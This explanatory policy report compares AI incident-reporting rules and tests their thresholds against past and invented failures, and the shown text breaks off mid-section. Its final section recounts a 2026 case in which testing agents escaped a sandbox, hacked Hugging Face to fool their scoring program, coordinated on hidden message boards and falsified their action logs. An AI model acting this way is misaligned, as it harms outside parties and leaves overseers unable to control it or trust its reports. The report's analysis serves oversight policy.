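# Which past AI failures would reporting thresholds have captured?

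## What is a reporting threshold, and how is it tested on past cases?

An AI incident reporting rule requires a company to tell a public authority when one of its AI systems fails in a way that the rule describes. Such rules are new. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and has since amended it, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Each law contains a reporting threshold, the set of conditions that determines which events a company must report. If an event fails to meet even one condition, the law does not require the company to report it, however alarming it is.

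It is hard to tell from its wording alone whether a reporting threshold is set at the right level. One way to check is to apply the threshold to past failures and see which ones would have had to be reported to a regulator.

### Why governments want reports

Safety tests before release mostly find the failures that testers thought to look for. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that emerges only after release can all cause failures that testers did not foresee. When that happens, the developer often holds the only early evidence. Its logs may show that a chatbot gave someone help with a weapon, but not what the person did next, and police who find the weapon may never see the logs. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this detection asymmetry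 and add that developers see most of the early signs but have the least institutional incentive to report them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, argues that a reporting system narrows this gap at fairly low cost, because firms have to report only when something goes wrong. Regulators learn of harms that nobody had listed in advance, and companies that share a weakness can work on it together.

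The European Commission gives four aims for the AI Act's reporting duty: early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. Some of these aims conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides, and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to report. American aviation addresses this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports. NASA has received more than two million since 1975. Legal reporting duties, including those in the AI laws, tend to serve accountability more than learning and mostly cover severe harm.

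Thresholds limit what companies must report because someone has to read the reports. *The California Report* cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it expects the benefits to be larger. It also warns that over-inclusive criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones, and advises starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later. With a narrow start, some real failures will not meet the threshold. Risk varies continuously, but a threshold divides it at one point, and the same report acknowledges that thresholds tend to be set where something can be measured.

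### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report* defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares one quantity, such as the computing used to train a model, with a set value. A reporting threshold combines several tests, only some of which involve numbers.

| Part | Question | An event that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Does the duty fall on this company? | The rule binds developers of models, and the failure happened at a firm that only built an app on one |
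| System | Does the rule cover this model or product? | Training the model took less computing than the rule's minimum |
| Kind of event | Is this one of the failures the rule lists? | The rule lists theft of a model, and the thieves took customers' emails |
| Harm | Was the result bad enough? | The rule requires a death, and the victim recovered |
| Causal link | Did the AI system contribute enough to the harm? | The attacker had finished planning before opening the chatbot |
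| Knowledge | Did the company that owes the report know of the event? | A customer saw the fault and never told the developer |
| Deadline | How soon after discovery must the report arrive? | None: a deadline sets the pace of the duty and does not remove it |

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive, has all seven. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

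A single weak clause can make a reporting rule ineffective. Wei and Heim give an example from American data-breach law. Some states exempted encrypted data from the duty to notify, so companies did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Whether an incident meets a harm threshold can depend on how events are counted. If the same fault injures one person in each of sixty cities, it could count as one event with sixty victims or as sixty events with one victim each. Only the first count would satisfy a rule that requires more than 50 casualties in a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's open problems. Counting related small events together is called aggregation. Gomez and colleagues note that European financial law requires banks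 to aggregate computer failures that share a root cause, while SB 53 has no such provision.

Another difficulty is establishing that the AI system caused the harm. A natural test is whether the harm would have happened without the system. That may be easy to answer for a theft by an automated program. But for psychological harm from long use of a chatbot, Gomez and colleagues found that the question has no answer at the level of any single conversation.

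### Incident, hazard and near miss

Suppose a self-driving car's software sometimes fails to detect cyclists. That fault is a hazard. If the car brakes late and barely avoids a cyclist, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused the harm a rule is concerned with but did not. If the car later hits someone, that harm has occurred.

The collision is an incident under both definitions discussed here, but the near miss is an incident under only one. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the terms used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, the environment, communities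 or property. If something involving an AI system could plausibly cause such harm but has not done so, the OECD calls it an AI hazard, so the car's near miss with the cyclist is a hazard. Wei and Heim would call it an incident, because they count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" for the underlying fault.

Other definitions also differ on whether an event must cause harm to count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an AI incident or malfunction that leads to one of four listed harms, which excludes near misses. SB 53 requires actual harm for three of its four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke them, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

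Whether a threshold requires actual harm or only potential harm can greatly affect how many incidents it captures. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody has the data to say whether AI failures are distributed similarly, but if they are, a rule that requires serious harm would miss nearly all the events engineers could learn from. Actual harm is easier to establish, though, because almost any bug "could have caused harm" with enough bad luck.

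### The back-test

Gomez and colleagues published the closest precedent for testing such rules on past cases. They built a framework of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether the framework would have triggered, at which gate, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed individual facts to see when the result changed. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

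A test on past cases should record why each discarded case failed, because the reason affects which changes to the threshold could capture it. Military targeting software fell under a scope exclusion. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A school shooting was discarded because OpenAI's chatbot was not in the causal chain, although the company had allegedly failed to pass on a warning from its own systems. Widening the scope could bring in the targeting software but not the other two cases, which both failed on the causal link.

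A back-test of a reporting rule applies the rule to a past case as if it had been in force and had covered that kind of company at the time. The steps are these:

1. Fix the facts. Write down what happened and what the company knew on each date, and keep whatever emerged later apart.
2. Treat the rule as in force on the day of the event, and ignore where the company has its offices, so that a Californian law can meet a case from Seoul. The rule's own limits on the type of company and the size of model stay in place.
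3. Take the parts of the threshold in order, from company to deadline. If a part is open to dispute, mark it and go on. If a part clearly fails, stop.
4. Record a verdict and the clause that decided it.

Each case gets one of four verdicts. It is *caught* if the rule requires a report, and *arguable* if that depends on a disputed reading of the rule. Cases where the company may never have known of the event are arguable, because they depend on what it means to "discover" an incident. A case is *outside scope* if the rule does not cover the company, the system or the kind of event. It is *below severity* if the rule covers the event but the harm is absent or too small. Harm counts as absent if the AI system plainly did not contribute to it.

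Stopping at the first criterion a case fails keeps the record simple, but it may leave out other reasons the case would not be reported. A case excluded today as outside scope might still fall below the severity threshold under a rule with wider scope.

A test on past cases should check separately whether a rule's wording covers the event and whether the rule was in force. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act applies only from 2027. The European Commission first announced that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would apply from August 2026. An amending law has since moved the main obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An accident in the autumn of 2026 might therefore fit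 the Act's definition exactly and still lead to no report, because the rule is not yet in force. That gap will close when the rule takes effect, but a gap will remain for any event that the wording leaves out.

### A worked example

A hypothetical rule, loosely modelled on one clause of SB 53, would require developers to report any loss of control of a model that causes bodily injury. It would apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers would have 15 days after discovering the incident to report it.

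Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A hospital uses the model to run an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The agent sorts medicine orders and has been told never to change a dose. On 1 March it changes twelve patients' doses. A pharmacist notices before anyone takes the medicine, and on 4 March the hospital tells Larkfield.

Larkfield passes the company test because it is a developer, and the model passes the system test because it is over the minimum. The kind of event is marked as disputed, because the agent broke an instruction but staff could have switched it off at any moment, so lawyers could disagree about whether this was a loss of control. The event fails the harm test because nobody was injured. The verdict is therefore "below severity", the deciding words are "causes bodily injury", and the event counts as a near miss.

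Suppose now that one patient takes a tenfold dose and spends a night in intensive care. The case meets the harm criterion and the causal link criterion, since the nurse gave the dose that the agent had entered and the screen displayed. The hospital knew on 1 March, but the duty to report is Larkfield's, and Larkfield learned of the event on 4 March, so the report is due by 19 March. The case is arguable because only "loss of control" remains in doubt. If the agent had also blocked the staff's attempts to switch it off, the case would be caught. If Larkfield had used only 5 × 10^25 operations to train the model, the case would be outside scope regardless of the harm, because the system would not qualify.

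### Limits of the method

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might make these judgement calls differently, a problem shared by anyone who tests a statute on past cases. For instance, they observe that the AI Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" requires a measure of seriousness that developers do not have. Some cases will remain open to dispute until a court or regulator supplies one.

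Hindsight is hard to keep out of a back-test because the public record of a well-known failure includes facts that emerged months later, in lawsuits or leaked messages. Relying on those facts makes a threshold look more effective than it would have been at the time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent investigative agency partly because some facts about an incident cannot be known when the report is due. The sample of cases is also skewed, since news-based collections over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues warn.

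It is also uncertain how companies would have behaved if they had been required to report. Some would have taken more care. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices, so a few of the failures in a back-test might never have happened. Others would have tried to avoid reporting. When the American road-safety regulator's requirements were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same defects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. A verdict of "caught" therefore means that the company would have been required to report the failure, not that it would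 have done so.

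## What does each rule require to be reported?

Testing reporting rules against past failures requires fixed definitions, which have to come from the legal texts because published summaries differ on what some of them contain. In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with nearly identical definitions. California's law is the only one of the three already in force, and the other two copy most of it.

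### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four types of event. The statute doesn't name them, so the labels here are for convenience.

- The weights clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
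- The catastrophe clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The loss-of-control clause covers loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury".
- The deception clause covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

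The catastrophe clause depends on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a size test and a conduct test. The size test is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of damage to property, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. To satisfy the conduct test, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
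- evade the control of its developer or user
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

The definition excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

The wording on human oversight excludes many incidents. If a criminal directs a model through every stage of a two-billion-dollar theft, the theft meets the size test but probably not the conduct test, because a human supervised the model.

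The meaning of "materialization" is less clear. Suppose a model acting alone attacks a payment network and could have destroyed two billion dollars' worth of property, but engineers stop it after ten million. On the ordinary reading, the risk did not materialize, because harm on the scale that defines it never occurred. A lawyer could reply that it materialized in part, since the clause begins with the word "harm" and gives no figure. That reply has some merit, but a company that did not want to report would have the stronger argument.

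The statute also does not define "loss of control", which is why the invented hospital case in the previous section was arguable. It does not define "bodily injury" either. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", but the weights and loss-of-control clauses omit "serious", so a broken finger would apparently be enough if a model that had escaped its controls caused it. Whether a mental breakdown is a bodily injury is open to dispute.

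The deception clause excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion does not cover a model that deceives its developer during a test meant only to measure programming skill. The developer then has to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute does not explain how to measure that.

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The minimum of 10^26 operations for a frontier model includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross it by continuing to train an older model. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not have to report. Incidents from a developer's internal use of a model count, because each report must state whether such use was involved. The statute encourages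 but does not require reports about models below the minimum.

The 15-day reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour reports of imminent danger go to a suitable authority, such as the police. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, and only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for them.

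SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The public cannot see the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office must publish an anonymised summary each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Another state agency will review the act's definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model every year and recommend changes, but its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

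### How the Californian definition shrank

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required many more reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the bill as it stood on 8 July. The statute differs from it in seven places that matter for a back-test:

| Element | Bill on 8 July 2025 | Statute |
|---|---|---|
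| Weights clause | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss-of-control clause | Death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property" | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception clause | Any such deception outside a test designed to elicit it | The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people, or one billion dollars | More than 50 people, or one billion dollars |
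| Counting of events | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model can conduct one or assist in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Models | Any foundation model of a covered developer | Frontier models only |

The change to the weights clause is the easiest to see in practice. If a thief copied the weights of Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, the July text would have given Larkfield 15 days to report the theft. Under the statute, Larkfield has nothing to report until someone gets hurt and the company learns that the injury came from the stolen copy. By then the thief may have had the model for a year. Requiring an injury here is odd, because early warning was one of the main reasons for having a reporting duty.

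Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" matters when many small harms add up to a large one. If a model ran the same fraud against a million people, the July text would have let a regulator add the losses together. The statute requires a single incident and doesn't provide for combining losses across incidents. Only the change in the casualty figure, from 100 to 50, makes the test slightly easier to meet.

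LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists further amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. When the committee met again on 11 September, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had come back because it was "substantially amended" on the Assembly floor (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". The concessions it lists include narrowing certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", lowering the maximum penalty from ten million dollars to one million, and dropping independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. According to the analysis, some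 advocates might not have had time to react to the new text. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 the day after the committee met.

### Why summaries of SB 53 disagree

SB 53 contains two different definitions of "critical safety incident". The one that governs reporting is in section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code. The other is in section 1107(c) of the Labor Code, among the whistleblower protections. In the Labor Code definition, the clause on model weights applies to any foundation model and covers theft that results in "death, bodily injury, or damage to, or loss of, property".

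The Labor Code definition plays only a small role, which is to help identify the "covered employees" whom the law protects. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards against thefts that would cause only financial loss may therefore have legal protection when she speaks up, even though her employer has no duty to report such a theft. Nothing in the statute explains this difference, which may be left over from an intermediate draft.

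The reporting definition is easy to confuse with the one in the Labor Code. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the reporting duty as covering "loss of control of a foundation model", but the reporting definition refers to a frontier model, and the "foundation" wording occurs only in the Labor Code. Anyone who relied on the Labor Code text would wrongly conclude that a company must report a theft of weights that causes a large financial loss but injures nobody, which the weights clause in the reporting definition does not require.

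### New York and Illinois

The original June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act was a different and broader law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of the California text and kept several of the original provisions.

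The compromise is the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which repeals and replaces the June text. Its four kinds of critical safety incident and its definition of catastrophic risk match California's word for word. The main difference is the deadline. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time in New York by delaying its own conclusion. Larkfield heard about the altered doses on 4 March. If the event qualified, its report would be due by 19 March in California and by 7 March in New York.

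New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Only large frontier developers face penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can also make rules. Those rules might eventually define "loss of control".

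The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) does not yet require any company to report, because the official code gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of the law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. Its main additions are compulsory outside audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Developers must report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The Illinois Senate Democrats give the deadline as 72 hours, with a 24-hour limit for some incidents.

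The three state laws will usually give the same result in a back-test, because New York and Illinois add no clause that could capture a past failure outside California's four. Their laws would only have brought a reportable event to the government's attention sooner.

### The broad definition that never took effect

The wording that New York repealed had a close relative in California. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Both texts list nearly the same four kinds of event:

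- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model (in SB 1047, only use that causes or materially enables a critical harm)

None of the first three requires anyone to be hurt, but each must also meet a second condition, which differs slightly between the two texts. Under SB 1047, the incident had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. Under the June 2025 RAISE Act, the incident only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", a test that Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* also describes. The June text also counted any known case of critical harm.

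This small difference in wording between RAISE and SB 1047 could change whether an incident must be reported. Suppose a model breaks out of a sealed test environment, and engineers shut it down within a minute. The escape arguably doesn't increase the danger to anyone, because it is stopped too quickly, but it is evidence that the danger was greater than the developer had believed. It would probably satisfy RAISE's wording, but whether it satisfied SB 1047's would be open to dispute.

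The two texts also define "critical harm" differently. SB 1047 covered mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, and other grave harms of comparable severity. RAISE set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Both applied only to very expensive models. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. RAISE set similar limits, with a lower cost limit for models distilled from larger ones.

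Neither definition has ever been legally binding, but both are useful for comparison because legislators in two states wrote them for the same companies that current laws cover. When a past failure meets the broad version but not the enacted one, the reason is almost always that the enacted version requires actual harm.

### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The EU has two reporting duties, one for AI systems with a high-risk use and one for the large general-purpose models that many AI systems are built on.

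*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report any serious incident. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The rule sets no minimum for computing power and depends instead on how a system is used. A system can be high-risk because of the job it does, for example in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk.

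Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

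This goes much further than SB 53 in one respect. One victim is enough, the injury need not come from a loss of control, and serious property damage qualifies even below a billion dollars. The word "indirectly" also covers longer chains of causes, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor harms the patient by giving the wrong treatment because of it. Near misses, however, don't count.

"Irreversible" may be the most restrictive word in the definition, because operators repair most blackouts and network failures within hours or days. A national power cut that ends the next morning is serious, but it's hard to call it irreversible unless it also destroyed equipment or records. Any deaths it caused would count under the first of the four harms instead.

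The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, but no final version appears to have followed. Under the draft, only significant infringements of fundamental rights on a large scale would count, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Article 3(49) contains no such limit. If a hiring system rejects one woman because of her sex, the words of the article seem to cover it, but the draft guidance would exclude it until the system had done the same to many others. Guidance does not bind the EU's courts, so a back-test should treat the single case as arguable.

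The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that spreads across several member states. Providers report to the national market surveillance authority where the incident happened. Companies that already report under equivalent rules, such as makers of medical devices, must file an Article 73 report only for infringements of fundamental rights.

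The start date is less clear. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk obligations. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its own date of 2 August 2026 may not have changed. But it binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Chapter III. Most likely, no provider has to report under Article 73 until those rules apply, which will be 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which the National Law Review describes as stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

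Even then, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems already on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office, part of the Commission, will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of those systems will send serious incident reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

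### The EU's rule for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

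A model is presumptively in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The lower threshold would have changed one of the verdicts on Larkfield. Its model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, so the hospital accident was outside California's scope no matter how badly patients were harmed, but the model is well above the European threshold. Keeping a model in-house may not take it out of scope, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

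"Without undue delay" sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, fills the gap for companies that sign its chapter on safety and security. It sorts serious incidents into four classes, and the clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Class in the Code | First report due within |
|---|---|
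| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying-out of a model's weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the Code, a company must report if it establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in causing the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code's category for harm to health expressly includes mental health, where SB 53's term "bodily injury" is much narrower.

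Three of the Code's four classes repeat harms from Article 3(49), but the cybersecurity class matches none of them. Signatories have committed to report cybersecurity breaches within five days. A company that has not signed the Code still has the duty in Article 55, but it can argue that a theft of model weights that has so far hurt nobody is not a "serious incident", because none of the four harms in Article 3(49) has occurred.

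OpenAI notified the AI Office of a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

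### Definitions and requests without legal force

The OECD's definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard are the broadest in the panel, but they don't require any company to report or any authority to receive reports. The OECD wrote them so that governments and researchers could count incidents and hazards consistently. Applying them to a past case shows whether it was an AI failure in the ordinary sense, which is useful when no binding rule covers it.

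In the United States, no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents as such, though privacy and securities laws can require disclosure of some of the same events. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements. In October 2026 the federal government asked developers to disclose incidents at once, but the request alone created no legal duty. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. That description is slightly too broad, because SB 53 and Article 55 require some reports, but it is accurate for any event those two rules don't cover.

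A federal document could gain some legal force through state law. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rule, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the federal standard would then violate California law by failing to meet it. New York has a similar provision and would also require copies of the reports. The October request would gain force this way only if a state first adopted a regulation that named it.

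Bills before Congress would go further, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December 2026, so they don't require companies to report anything, and their sponsors can still rewrite them. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text have no legal force either, but their wording is final, so they are a more stable basis for testing past failures.

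### The panel in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Probably no duty before December 2027; guidance still a draft |
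| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | A serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No undue delay; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Article 55 in force; Code voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (above 10^26 operations) | Weights clause, catastrophe clause, loss-of-control clause or deception clause | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
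| New York, amended RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Closely follows California | 72 hours; 24 hours for some incidents | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Mostly takes effect 1 January 2027 |
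| Broad version, SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars | One of four events that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | California Attorney General | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Broad version, RAISE Act of June 2025 | Large developers of similarly costly models | Critical harm, or one of four events that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it | 72 hours | New York Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Repealed before it took effect |
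| OECD definitions | Nobody | Incident: harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. Hazard: an event that could plausibly lead to such harm | None | None | Not binding |
| Federal request of October 2026 | AI developers, by choice | Incidents | At once | Federal government | Not binding |

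## Would failures during testing and internal use have been reported?

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment that should have had no outside connection. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, over the internet and got into its servers. OpenAI disclosed this publicly, but California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that SB 53 had not required a report to the state.

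### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI began the tests on 7 July. The attack peaked on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

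OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings and OpenAI's own 37-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined it anyway.

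Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found commands or results that did not match what the agent had run. All the examples they saw were small trials, though they could not rule out larger ones that were better hidden.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' continued compromises of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who calls it an open question what OpenAI knew and when. The answer would affect when a report was due under any reporting duty, because the deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident.

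### The clauses that require injury or catastrophe

OpenAI is a frontier developer, and this back-test assumes that training its prototype took more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 would then cover both the company and the system, so whether the failure would have been reportable depends on the four clauses.

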